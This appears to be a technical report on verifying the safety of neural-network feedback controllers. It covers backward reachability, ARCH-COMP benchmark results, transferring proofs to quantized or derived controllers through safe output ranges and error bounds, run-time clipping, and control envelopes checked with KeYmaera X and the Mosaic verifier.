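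### Searching backward from the unsafe states

A backward analysis computes the states that lead into a given set. When the plant has a disturbance, a state may reach the set if some disturbance takes it there, and it must reach the set if every disturbance does. For example, if x⁺ = 0.5x + ε with |ε| ≤ 0.05 and the target is |x| ≤ 0.1, the states that may reach the target in one step satisfy |x| ≤ 0.3, and those that must reach it satisfy |x| ≤ 0.1. Proving that the loop avoids unsafe states requires an over-approximation of the states that may reach them. Proving that the loop reaches a goal requires an under-approximation of the states that must reach it.

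Finding the states that can lead to a target is harder than computing the states that follow from a starting set, because a network has no simple inverse. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) encodes the plant and network as a mixed-integer program and finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable among states whose successor can lie in the target. The program needs bounds on the network over a region of states, initially the full operating region. FABRIC then repeats the calculation on the resulting box, extending an earlier refinement scheme to nonlinear plants.

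Crude interval bounds are enough to show how this works. We use them to check which states in [−1, 1] could move above 1 in the small plant without a disturbance.

1. On the full region u is at most 0.7, so 1.2x must exceed 0.3, which leaves x > 0.25.
2. On [0.25, 1] the output is at most −0.175, so 1.2x must exceed 1.175, which leaves x > 0.979.
3. On [0.979, 1] the output is at most −0.685, so x would have to exceed 1.4. No states remain.

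For the "must" set, FABRIC looks for a box inside the over-approximation and runs a forward analysis to check that all the box's successors are in the target. One variant shrinks the box towards its centre until the check passes, and others choose the box by sampling.

FABRIC then divides the horizon between forward and backward analysis. An avoidance proof requires that no forward set contain unsafe states and that the last one not overlap any of the backward "may" sets. A reach proof requires that the last forward set lie inside the backward "must" set. Whether combining the two analyses saves time depends on the system. On a unicycle benchmark with 47 forward and 3 backward steps, the medium-sized network took 1,158 seconds by forward analysis alone. FABRIC took 261 seconds for the reach property and 260 for the avoidance property, less than half as long in total. On a rigid-body benchmark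 with six state variables, forward analysis took 5,823 seconds and FABRIC's two proofs took about 10,800. On the easiest system, forward analysis took about 2 seconds and FABRIC took 17.

### From a finite horizon to all time

A finite computation can prove safety for all time if it reaches a fixed point, where another step adds no new states. Let S be the union of the enclosures computed up to step t. If the enclosure for step t + 1 lies inside S, then S is an invariant set, because every state in S belongs to one of these enclosures and its successor belongs to the next, which also lies inside S. If S contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe forever.

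In the small plant, the zonotope calculation from [−1, 1] reaches a fixed point after one step, because the resulting set, [−0.85, 0.85], lies inside the starting set. Using separate intervals without splitting never reaches a fixed point, because the intervals grow by a factor of 1.9 at each step.

Backward analysis can end the same way. Bak and Tran's proof for the aircraft networks ended when no predecessors remained. For x⁺ = 0.5x, the predecessors of the unsafe set |x| > 1 are the states with |x| > 2, which are already unsafe, so the search ends immediately.

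A fixed point cannot always be found. The over-approximation may grow faster than the true set shrinks, and some models never return to an earlier set. In the cruise-control benchmark, both cars keep moving forward, so their positions don't repeat. To find a fixed point, one would have to rewrite the model in terms of the gap between the cars and their speeds. FABRIC and CLIPPER both use a fixed number of steps, and all the ARCH-COMP specifications for neural-network controllers have finite time limits.

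### What the tools can verify

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools and 12 benchmarks from the 2025 competition. Four of the tools returned for the 2026 competition, which used the same benchmarks and hardware. Sasaki and colleagues found that what these four could prove or disprove had hardly changed. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

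The table gives run times in seconds from 2026 for the three tools that keep the network's output constant between samples. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
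| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | no proof | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |
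| Cart and pole | 4 | 500 | 227, smaller starting set | no proof | no proof |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. CORA verifies the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds, while nobody has solved the docking problem, which has four variables and linear dynamics. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its nonlinear safety condition, which limits the speed according to the distance from the target. The cart and pole is hard because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, giving 500 steps in which errors can build up. CORA's proof for this problem covers a starting set 40 percent as wide as the original in each of the four dimensions, or under 3 percent of the original volume.

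Much of the success comes from splitting the starting set. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divides it into 1,024 parts, while JuliaReach doesn't split it and succeeds only with a starting set a hundredth as wide in each varying dimension. Training matters too. The navigation benchmark's two networks have the same architecture, but engineers trained the robust one on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verifies it about 180 times faster than the other. All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

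The result can depend on exactly how the loop is modeled. For a single pendulum, the three tools in the table proved the specification, but the fourth tool, immrax, which updates the network's output continuously, found a violation. On attitude control, immrax's result is unclear because the report's table lists a violation but its text describes a proof.

To evaluate CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues also changed the model, replacing the differential equations of the 2025 benchmarks with discrete steps (forward Euler integration). They found sampled trajectories that break the specification in four of the 12 instances they tested. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach had all proved three of these four specifications for the continuous plants, one for the single pendulum and two for an oscillating cart with different controllers.

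Of the eight instances whose specifications appear to hold, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. CORA was faster on the unicycle, taking 13 seconds to CLIPPER's 79, and about three times faster on the standard navigation network. CLIPPER has a much clearer advantage over the mixed-integer tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which took about 3,900 and 16,300 seconds on the unicycle and can't handle sigmoid or tanh networks. CLIPPER and the adapted CORA and CROWN-Reach all failed on docking and the quadrotor. However, CORA and CROWN-Reach had both verified the quadrotor in continuous time, so the comparison is weak evidence of which tool is better on the original problems.

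In all of these runs, CLIPPER split states but never neurons, because most of the error came from approximating the plant. Only 7 of the unicycle controller's 500 neurons could switch in the first pass. For controllers of this size, then, the network is no longer the main obstacle it seemed to be in 2018.

### When the controller reads a noisy estimate

The competition benchmarks give the controller the exact state. A real controller reads x + e, where the error e comes from sensors or from an estimation algorithm. If |e| ≤ η, the network must be bounded over a set of inputs that extends η beyond the reachable states, while the plant still moves from the true state. In the small plant this gives

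x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.7e.

The safe set stays invariant as long as 0.5 + 0.7η ≤ 1, so the loop tolerates errors up to about 0.71. Much smaller errors can prevent convergence to the origin. With η = 0.05, the state is only guaranteed to approach the region |x| ≤ 0.07, since a persistent error can hold it at the edge. The loop is then practically stable but no longer asymptotically stable.

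A zonotope or linear bound represents the error e with its own symbol, and with a new symbol at every step if the error can change freely. If the estimate comes from a filter with memory, its error depends on earlier measurements, so the filter's internal variables must be added to the state. A cart and pendulum with four state variables and four estimates then becomes an eight-dimensional problem.

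With a camera, the error has no simple formula. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on an emergency-braking system whose controller receives an image and the car's speed. In place of the camera, a generative network produces the image from the distance to the obstacle and four small random inputs redrawn at each step. The verifier can treat the image generator and controller as a single network and bound its output over all permitted random inputs. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe, some without analyzing the network, because drag alone would stop the car in time even if the controller never braked. The other 2,752 cells remain undecided. All the proofs assume that the generator can produce every image the real camera might deliver.

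## How does a verified original network yield a safe output range?

A closed-loop safety proof for one controller can also cover others. At every control step, the verification tool computes a set of states that the plant may occupy and a set of outputs that the network may produce in those states. If the proof shows that every output in the second set is safe from every state in the first, any other controller whose outputs stay within the same sets is also safe. The output sets then form a safe output range, which an engineer can use as the specification for a derived controller.

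### The transfer argument

Suppose that the proof for the original network π has produced state sets X₀, …, X_T and output sets U₀, …, U_{T−1} with these properties:

1. X₀ contains every starting state, and no X_k contains an unsafe state.
2. For every x in X_k, the output π(x) lies in U_k.
3. For every x in X_k and every u in U_k, the next state f(x, u) lies in X_{k+1}.

For a continuous-time plant, the motion from any x in X_k under any constant u in U_k must also stay safe between samples.

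Suppose a derived controller π′ has its output π′(x) in U_k for every x in X_k, at each step k before T. Then the closed loop with π′ is safe up to step T. The proof is by induction. The loop starts in X₀. If its state x at step k lies in X_k, the output u = π′(x) lies in U_k, so by property 3 the next state lies in X_{k+1}. The state therefore lies in X_k at every step k up to T, and none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

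The induction does not use Property 2. The original network helps to find the sets, because a working controller's outputs are a natural place to look for safe ones, but the derived controller π′ does not have to resemble that network. It can have a different architecture or even be a lookup table.

The only remaining check is one input-output property of π′ per control step. If these properties hold and X_T lies inside a goal region, π′ also reaches the goal by step T. If a state x belongs to several of the sets X_k, π′(x) must lie in all the corresponding output sets. This is always possible because π(x) lies in all of them. If the proof uses a single invariant set S instead of the sequence, the same argument shows that π′ is safe for all time.

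### When the proof relies on the link between state and output

In Property 3, x and u vary independently, and many correct proofs do not establish this property. In the small plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the original controller u = −0.7x has the output range [−0.7, 0.7] over the safe set [−1, 1]. The zonotope calculation in the previous section proved that the next state lies within ±0.85, but it relies on u being strongly negative when x is large and positive. Property 3 would also require the output 0.7 to be safe at x = 1, where it moves the state to 1.9, outside the safe set. The overall output range is therefore not a safety specification, even though the range and the proof are both correct.

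An engineer who takes an interval from such a proof has to repeat the closed-loop check with it, computing the next states for all x in X_k and all u in U_k, chosen independently, and confirming that they all lie in X_{k+1}. If any don't, the interval is too wide for that set of states.

Whether this extra check is necessary depends on how the tool connects the network to the plant. The method in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* first estimates the network's output set and then passes it to the plant as an input set, which is the form that property 3 needs. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) puts the equations of the network and the plant into one mixed-integer program, so the solver considers only the outputs that the network produces at each state. Taylor models also preserve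 this link between state and output. In practice, the tools that prove the most tend to produce output ranges that an engineer can't reuse directly.

However, a proof that keeps the link still covers any other controller π′ that satisfies everything the proof used about π. For example, *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese, 2025) bounds a network between two linear functions of the state and computes the reachable set from those bounds. The calculation uses nothing else about the network, so it also holds for any controller that lies between the same linear functions on the same states.

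Lal and Prabhakar (2023), in *Abstraction-based Safety Analysis of Linear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, give a general form of this idea. To speed up verification, they merge neurons of a large network to get a smaller one whose weights are intervals, so one input can lead to many outputs. The interval network defines a relation, a set of input-output pairs that includes every pair (x, π(x)). If the closed loop is safe for the whole relation, it is safe for π and for any other controller whose pairs all belong to the relation. The allowed outputs can depend on the state. In the small plant, the relation |u + 0.7x| ≤ 0.5 allows the output −0.2 at x = 1 but excludes 0.7.

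### A separate range for each cell

The simplest way to restore the link is to divide the states into cells and give each cell its own range. In the small plant, no single range works for the whole safe set, because the output must be at most −0.2 at x = 1 and at least 0.2 at x = −1.

For a cell [a, b], every next state stays within [−1, 1] if 1.2a + u ≥ −1 and 1.2b + u ≤ 1. The widest safe range for the cell is therefore

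−1 − 1.2a ≤ u ≤ 1 − 1.2b.

Splitting the safe set at 0 and ±0.5 gives four cells:

| Cell | Outputs of the original | Next states for any x and u in these two intervals | Widest safe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1] | [−0.7, −0.35] | [−0.1, 0.85] | [−1.6, −0.2] |
| [0, 0.5] | [−0.35, 0] | [−0.35, 0.6] | [−1, 0.4] |
| [−0.5, 0] | [0, 0.35] | [−0.6, 0.35] | [−0.4, 1] |
| [−1, −0.5] | [0.35, 0.7] | [−0.85, 0.1] | [0.2, 1.6] |

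All the next states in the third column lie within [−1, 1], so the original network's outputs pass the independent check in every cell. The transfer argument then applies to each cell, so any controller whose output stays within the current cell's range keeps the state in the safe set for all time. On a boundary such as x = 0.5, the output can lie in either cell's range, because each range guarantees a safe next state.

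In a cell of width w, the widest safe range has width 2 − 1.2w, so the range widens toward 2 as the cells shrink. The table shows the effect of dividing [−1, 1] into equal cells. Its last column gives the largest error relative to the original network, 0.5 − 0.7w, that the same interval check can prove safe.

| Number of cells | Width of the widest safe range | Does the original satisfy it? | Largest provable error |
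|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no safe range | no | none |
| 2 | 0.8 | no | none |
| 4 | 1.4 | yes | 0.15 |
| 8 | 1.7 | yes | 0.325 |
| 16 | 1.85 | yes | 0.4125 |
| Limit | 2 | yes | 0.5 |

With two cells, the safe range on [0, 1] is [−1, −0.2]. For inputs near zero, the original network outputs values close to zero, which lie outside this range. So a safe controller fails a sound specification because the cells are too coarse.

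Dividing each variable's range into four gives 256 cells for a four-variable cart and pendulum and 16.8 million for the 12-variable quadrotor, so it is better to split only where the safe ranges are tight. In the small plant, the two middle cells can be merged into [−0.5, 0.5], where the safe range is [−0.4, 0.4] and the original network's outputs stay within ±0.35. Splitting can also be a good use of computing time. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* presents a method that is faster than an earlier one but gives looser bounds, and dividing the input set more than made up for the lost precision.

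With several outputs, there may be no single widest safe range. Suppose a plant with two actuators is safe whenever u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. The engineer can require u₁ ≤ 0.5 and u₂ ≤ 0.5, or u₁ ≤ 0.9 and u₂ ≤ 0.1. Both choices are safe and neither contains the other, so the engineer has to decide which actuator needs the wider range.

### Three forms of specification

The derived controller can be specified in three practical ways. The observed range of a cell contains the outputs that the original network produces there. The widest safe range contains every output that is safe for every state in the cell. An error bound ε requires |π′(x) − π(x)| ≤ ε at every state x.

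For the small plant, an error e in the output changes the closed loop to x⁺ = 0.5x + e. If |x| ≤ 1 and |e| ≤ ε, the next state is at most 0.5 + ε away from zero, so any ε up to 0.5 keeps |x| ≤ 1. No larger ε works, because an error above 0.5 at x = 1 would push the next state above 1.

The following table applies the three specifications to five controllers, with four cells for the ranges and ε = 0.5. The lookup table outputs −0.5 on [0.5, 1] and −0.2 on [0, 0.5), with the signs reversed for negative states.

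| Derived controller | Observed range | Widest safe range | Error bound | Safe in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| u = −0.6875x | fail | pass | pass | yes |
| u = −1.5x | fail | pass | fail | yes |
| u = −0.2x | fail | fail | pass | yes |
| u = 0.7x | fail | fail | fail | no |

The observed range is easy to obtain, but it is too strict at the ends of each cell. The original network reaches the limits of its range there, so almost any change makes the check fail. For example, the truncated copy u = −0.6875x stays within 0.0125 of the original, but at x = 0.5 it outputs −0.34375, just outside the observed range [−0.7, −0.35]. Verification tools usually give ranges somewhat wider than the exact ones, which leaves a little room, but how much depends on the tool's imprecision, not on what is safe.

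The widest safe range does not depend on the original's outputs, and it accepts u = −1.5x, which differs from the original by up to 0.8. It is the best choice when the derived controller may behave quite differently from the original, such as after retraining. It rejects u = −0.2x because that controller reaches the safe limit at x = 1, so however small the last cell is, the controller's output at the cell's left end is slightly above the permitted maximum.

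The error bound is a single number, which suits quantization. Teuber and colleagues note in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that sound quantization techniques automate the choice of precision but leave the safety proof to the user. A closed-loop proof with an error bound supplies the missing part. The disadvantage is that the worst state and direction determine ε. At x = 1, the original's output of −0.7 could rise by 0.5 or fall by 1.5 before the next state became unsafe. At x = 0, it could move by 1 in either direction. An error bound that varies with the state, |e| ≤ 1 − 0.5|x|, recovers some of this freedom.

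An engineer can check a range by analyzing only the derived controller, but checking an error bound requires analyzing both networks on the same input.

### Finding the largest error bound

To find a large ε, one can repeat the closed-loop proof with different values and use bisection:

1. Confirm that the proof succeeds with ε = 0, and set the lower limit to 0.
2. Try increasing values until the proof fails, and set the upper limit to the value that failed.
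3. Run the closed-loop verifier with an unknown error e added to the network's output at every step, where |e| ≤ ε and ε is halfway between the limits.
4. If the proof succeeds, raise the lower limit to this ε. If it fails, lower the upper limit to this ε.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the limits are close enough, then use the lower limit.

With the interval check on four cells and an upper limit of 1, the proof fails at 0.5 and 0.25, succeeds at 0.125, fails at 0.1875 and 0.1563, and succeeds at 0.1406. After these six runs, the largest proven value is close to 0.15, the most this check can prove. The plant tolerates 0.5, so a failed run may mean only that the analysis is too coarse. It is worth trying more cells, or a tool that tracks how u depends on x, before settling for a small ε.

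Bisection assumes that if a tool can prove safety for one ε, it can also do so for every smaller ε. A closed loop that is safe for one ε is also safe for every smaller one, but a tool's heuristics can occasionally make the proof fail at a smaller value. Bisection may then miss the largest ε that can be proved safe, but the ε it returns has always been proved safe.

T S and colleagues use steps like these in their tool Nexus, but they choose ε in advance. Nexus represents the network's output as a Taylor model and adds ε to the model's error interval at every control step. If the proof succeeds, a second program generates fixed-point code whose output error stays within ε. Nexus proved 7 of 12 benchmarks safe with ε = 0.001 and 8 with ε = 0.00001.

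Bisection suits the additional benchmark, a car that has to climb out of a valley, because the largest provable ε lies between the two values tested. Bisecting on a logarithmic scale would find that value to within 4 percent in seven runs. The successful run took 66 seconds, including code generation, so the search might take about eight minutes.

The benefit of a larger ε may be small. When T S and colleagues raised ε by a factor of 100, the running time of the generated code fell from 14 to 12 clock cycles for the inverted pendulum and from 27 to 23 for a single pendulum, but rose from 39 to 40 for a small cruise controller. They also changed other settings between these runs, so the figures are only a rough measure of the effect of ε.

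An error bound is incomplete without the set of states on which it holds, and this set must come from the proof that includes the error. Suppose the small plant starts within ±0.5 and, under the original network, never leaves that interval. With errors of up to 0.4, the state can move from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to 0.725, approaching 0.8. A derived controller tested only on ±0.5 could soon encounter states on which it was never tested. Nexus avoids this by adding ε before it extracts the state ranges, which it then passes to the code generator.

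The largest safe ε also depends on the horizon. From the same starting set, it is 0.75 for one step and 0.583 for two, and it approaches 0.5 as the horizon grows. The largest ε proved safe for a short horizon is therefore too large for a longer one.

Repeating the reachability analysis for each ε can be slow. Instead, one can bound how far the error can push the state from the original trajectory and enlarge the existing reachable sets by that amount. In the small plant, each step halves the accumulated deviation and adds at most ε, so the deviation never exceeds ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + … = 2ε.

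Ajeyemi and colleagues prove a continuous-time version. Let M bound the difference between the two controllers' outputs, let ℓ bound the effect of the output on the plant's rate of change, and let c bound the rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. For constant c, their theorem reduces to

deviation at time t ≤ ℓM(eᶜᵗ − 1)/c.

If c is negative, trajectories move closer together and the deviation stays below ℓM/|c|. If c is positive, the bound grows exponentially and soon becomes useless. The theorem assumes M is known, so an engineer would first have to compute it for a derived controller.

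The largest safe ε is not always the best choice. At ε = 0.5 the small plant can stay at x = 1 forever, which is safe but far from the target.

### How much of this is published?

The closest published match to the error-bound procedure is a thesis by Bachiri (2025), *Optimization and Code Verification for Embedded Systems Based on Intelligent Controllers*. She verifies a property of the original network, then increases a disturbance on its outputs until the property no longer holds. The largest disturbance at which it still holds becomes the permitted error for a precision-tuning tool. If the tool finds a fixed-point format within that error, the quantized network also satisfies the property. Previously, users of the tool had to choose the error themselves, with no guarantee that quantization would preserve the network's behaviour.

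Bachiri applies the method to input-output properties of the ACAS Xu networks, so the analysis does not include the plant. The guarantee also has a gap, because the tool estimates the range of each internal value by running the network on sample inputs, and an input outside the sample could produce a value too large for the chosen format.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model Reduction* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) includes the plant but transfers the proof in the opposite direction. It replaces a large controller with a small one, bounds the difference ρ between their outputs, and enlarges the small network's output set to cover the large one's. The plant then receives this enlarged set independently of the state, as property 3 requires, and the reachability calculation covers the time between samples. For a cruise controller, replacing five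 layers of 20 neurons with two layers of five cut the computing time for a three-second horizon from 12.4 to 1.1 seconds.

The algorithm contains an error. It enlarges the output set by ρ/2, but the paper's definition of ρ requires enlarging it by ρ. For example, if one network always outputs 0 and the other always outputs 1, then ρ = 1, and enlarging {0} by 0.5 gives [−0.5, 0.5], which does not contain 1. Using ρ instead of ρ/2 fixes the method, but the cruise-control result needs to be recomputed with the full difference of 1.0234.

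*Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) derives safe sets for individual cells of the state space. It divides the possible controllers into groups and computes where each group can take the plant from each cell. A group that can take the plant from a cell into an obstacle is unsafe in that cell, and a cell with no safe group left is itself unsafe. Any network that stays within the safe groups is safe, and the method doesn't need an original network.

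Their groups consist of linear formulas u = Kx + b, which keep the link between state and output. In the small plant, every controller u = −Kx with K between 0.2 and 2.2 is safe on the whole interval [−1, 1], and the interval doesn't need to be divided into smaller cells. But unlike output ranges, the method assumes a continuous controller, and rounding in a fixed-point copy makes the output change in small steps.

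*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) applies induction to the layers of a network instead of the steps of a closed loop. The method reuses the sets that enclosed each layer's values in the original network's safety proof. If every layer of a retrained network maps the set before it into the set after it, the final output is still safe. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run in parallel.

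Other work derives the copy's output range after compression. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) uses a guaranteed error to compute lower and upper bounds on the quantized network's outputs. *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation* (2024) starts its repair from such a range. An engineer could compare these ranges with each cell's safe range.

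None of these works states the cell-by-cell transfer from a verified original to a derived controller. The transfer, the comparison of the three specifications, the bisection procedure and all the calculations for the small plant were derived for this report. They use only standard arguments, but they have not been scrutinized as a published proof would be.

### Clipping the output at run time

Instead of proving that a derived controller stays within its range, an engineer can force it to do so. If [l, h] is the safe range for the current cell, the machine applies

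u = min(h, max(l, π′(x))).

Clipping leaves an output within the range unchanged and moves any other output to the nearest limit. The transfer argument holds for every network, including an untrained one, because the clipped output always lies in the permitted range. Within one cell, clipping the output u to the lower limit l and upper limit h is a small ReLU layer, l + ReLU(u − l) − ReLU(u − h), so a verification tool can include it in its analysis.

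The widest safe range is the best one to clip to because it interferes least. For example, clipping to it never changes the output of u = −0.6875x. Clipping to an error bound would require running the original network alongside the derived one, which defeats the purpose of replacing the original.

Several practical details can break the guarantee:

- The clip has to come after all other arithmetic, and its own limits must round inward. With four fractional bits, the limit u ≤ −0.2 becomes u ≤ −0.25. The nearest value, −0.1875, would be unsafe at x = 1.
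- If the measured state is uncertain, the output has to satisfy the ranges of all the cells that could contain the true state. Near x = 0.5, this leaves [−1, −0.2].
- A state outside all the cells has no safe range, so the machine needs a separate emergency response.

A common objection to methods of this kind is the amount of computation they need at run time. Sun and Shoukry criticize methods that restrict a controller's output for being computationally demanding, tied to particular controller structures or dependent on assumptions about the model. A table of precomputed ranges needs only a lookup and two comparisons per output, but a fine grid takes up a lot of memory, as the ACAS Xu lookup table did.

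Clipping can also hide a bad controller. For example, suppose a network computes u = 0.7x and its output is clipped to the exact limits at each state. At x = 0.6 the network outputs 0.42, which is clipped to 0.28, and the state moves to 1. There the clipped output is −0.2 at every step, so the state stays at 1. Ajeyemi and colleagues describe the same problem in safety filters, which change a controller's output as little as possible to keep the state safe. These filters can create new resting points away from the target, some of which attract nearby states. If the output is clipped often, the derived controller probably needs repair.

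The permitted set can enforce stability as well as safety. In *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) build the restriction into the network as a projection layer, which replaces an output outside the permitted set with one inside it. They take the set from robust control, a branch of control theory that guarantees stability under worst-case disturbances. On several tasks, their controllers performed better on average than existing robust controllers and were more stable in the worst case than networks trained by reinforcement learning without the projection.

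## Can the safe output range be derived from the physics of the plant?

The safe output ranges in the previous section came from a closed-loop proof about one particular network. If the equations of the plant are known, an engineer can derive safe ranges without analyzing a network. The engineer works out a rule, called a control envelope, that specifies which actions are safe in each state. The engineer then proves that following this rule keeps the plant safe, and requires any network to choose only actions that the envelope allows.

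For the small plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with |x| ≤ 1, the envelope is

−1 − 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 1 − 1.2x.

The derivation uses the growth factor 1.2 and the limit on |x|, but not the original controller's gain of −0.7. The widest safe ranges from the previous section approach this envelope as the cells shrink.

This example is easy because the control input has no bound. Suppose instead that the actuator can only deliver |u| ≤ 0.1. From x = 0.6, even the strongest correction moves the state to 0.62, and the state then keeps growing until it leaves the safe set. Only states with |x| ≤ 0.5 can be kept in the safe set indefinitely. So an envelope needs an invariant set as well as a list of permitted actions, and finding the invariant set is usually the hard part.

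### A cruise controller in differential dynamic logic

VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, starts from an envelope already proved safe in differential dynamic logic. This logic is used to reason about programs that mix computer steps with differential equations, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs written in it.

Their running example is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars, v the rate at which the gap changes (negative when the follower is closing in), and a the rate at which v changes. Braking makes v rise, so full braking is a = B and full acceleration is a = −A. The safety claim has the form

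initial condition → [(choose a; follow p′ = v, v′ = a for at most T seconds)*] p > 0.

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means the loop may repeat any number of times. "Choose a" is nondeterministic, so the claim covers every controller that picks its actions from the envelope.

To prove a claim about unlimited repetition, one needs a loop invariant, which is an invariant set written as a formula. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) takes the same approach to a train's braking controller. For the cruise controller, the invariant is

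2Bp > v².

It says that the gap is larger than v²/2B, the distance the follower still needs if it brakes fully. (The published version has ≥ here, but at equality full braking ends with p = 0, which is a collision. The published differential equation also gives a the opposite sign from the rest of the model. The version here uses the sign for which the proof works.)

Full braking is always permitted. Any other action between −A and B must satisfy two conditions:

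1. 2B(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)²
2. −v > Ta, or v > 0, or v² < 2ap

Condition 1 requires the invariant to hold after the full T seconds. Condition 2 deals with the time in between. To see why it is enough, let g = 2Bp − v², which has to stay positive. Its derivative is g′ = 2v(B − a), and a is at most B, so g can fall only while the gap is shrinking. If the gap shrinks throughout the period, g is lowest at the end, where condition 1 covers it. If the gap is growing at the start, g is lowest at the start or the end. The remaining possibility is that the gap shrinks and then grows. In that case g is lowest at the turning point, where v = 0 and the gap is p − v²/2a, and this is positive exactly when v² < 2ap. (For a = 0, condition 1 is enough.)

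Teuber and colleagues set A = B = 100 and T = 0.1. The table shows what the envelope allows with these values at a closing speed of 25.

| Gap p | Gap needed for full braking | Permitted a |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.125 | −100 to 100 |
| 5 | 3.125 | above 21.6, up to 100 |
| 3.2 | 3.125 | above 96.3, up to 100 |
| 3 | 3.125 | outside the invariant |

At a gap of 50, any network output is safe, because even full acceleration for a tenth of a second leaves room to stop. At a gap of 5, the output has to be a braking command, though the braking doesn't need to be very hard.

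### From the proof to a question about the network

A network verifier cannot directly check an envelope written as a program. A technique called ModelPlex translates the envelope into an arithmetic formula that relates the values before a control decision to the values after it. If the formula holds for given before and after values, the envelope has a run that makes exactly that change. For the cruise controller, the formula requires that a either equals B or meets the two conditions above, and that the controller does not change p or v.

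Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, describe three uses for the formula. A monitor can check each action while the machine runs and replace a bad one with a fallback such as braking. A shield can instead take the action that the network ranks highest among the permitted ones. VerSAILLE uses the formula before deployment, to ask whether the network could ever choose an action that the envelope forbids:

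for every p and v with 2Bp > v², does the network's output a satisfy the ModelPlex formula?

This is an input-output property with no differential equation or time horizon, but if it holds, the cars never collide. The argument is the same induction as before, and the KeYmaera X proof shows that every permitted action preserves the invariant until the next decision.

To formalize the argument, Teuber and colleagues define the network's nondeterministic mirror, a program that behaves exactly like the network. They prove that if a sound verifier finds no input that satisfies the invariant and violates the ModelPlex formula, the safety claim also holds when the mirror replaces the envelope. The theorem covers the common feed-forward networks, including those with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh neurons.

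The proof assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, so an envelope without a margin may fail under small output errors. An engineer can also restrict the guarantee to the range of values on which the network was trained, here gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200. The restricted model excludes any run that leaves this range, so the guarantee does not cover a follower that falls more than 100 behind and later catches up.

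### How Mosaic handles the polynomial constraints

The query contains squares and products, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. It also combines its conditions with "and" and "or" in arbitrary ways. Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, in a fixed format. Mosaic, the second contribution of Teuber and colleagues, breaks the query into pieces that such a verifier can handle:

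1. Add linear approximations of each polynomial constraint. For example, p ≥ v²/2B certainly holds if p ≥ 50 when v is between 50 and 100, and if p ≥ 12.5 when v is between 0 and 50. The original constraint stays in the query, so the query keeps its meaning.
2. Split the input space into regions that don't overlap, so that each region has a single linear query in the standard format.
3. Run a linear verifier on each region and collect all the counterexamples. Around any counterexample, a ReLU network is a single linear function on some polytope (a region with flat sides), so the verifier can return the whole polytope.
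4. Check each polytope against the original polynomial constraints with a solver for nonlinear arithmetic, and discard the ones that violate only the approximation.

Step 4 makes the method complete as well as sound. Approximation alone would produce false alarms, and running the solver on the entire network would be too slow. On one polytope the solver handles only a linear function, so the difficulty depends on the number of inputs, not the number of neurons.

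The split in step 2 also saves a lot of computation. One of the aircraft queries has up to 39 trillion logically possible combinations of linear constraints, and Mosaic reduces it to about 19,000 verifier queries. The cruise-control query needs only 20 verifier queries. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 neurons.

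None of six general-purpose solvers decided the cruise-control query when given it directly, together with the network. Three hit the 12-hour limit, one ran out of memory and two returned "unknown". Mosaic's implementation, N³V, took 87 seconds to find the faults in one network and 124 seconds to finish its proof for a retrained version.

### What the verifier found

For cruise control, Teuber and colleagues trained one network with two layers of 64 neurons and another with four. The larger one chose a forbidden action on about 3 percent of its inputs, including some near p = 5 and v = −25, where the envelope requires braking. A simulation from there ended in a crash. They retrained the network with about 13 percent of the training runs starting in the faulty regions. After two rounds, the only states not proved safe had a gap below 0.08 and a relative speed between −2 and 0.1, and an emergency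 brake can cover those.

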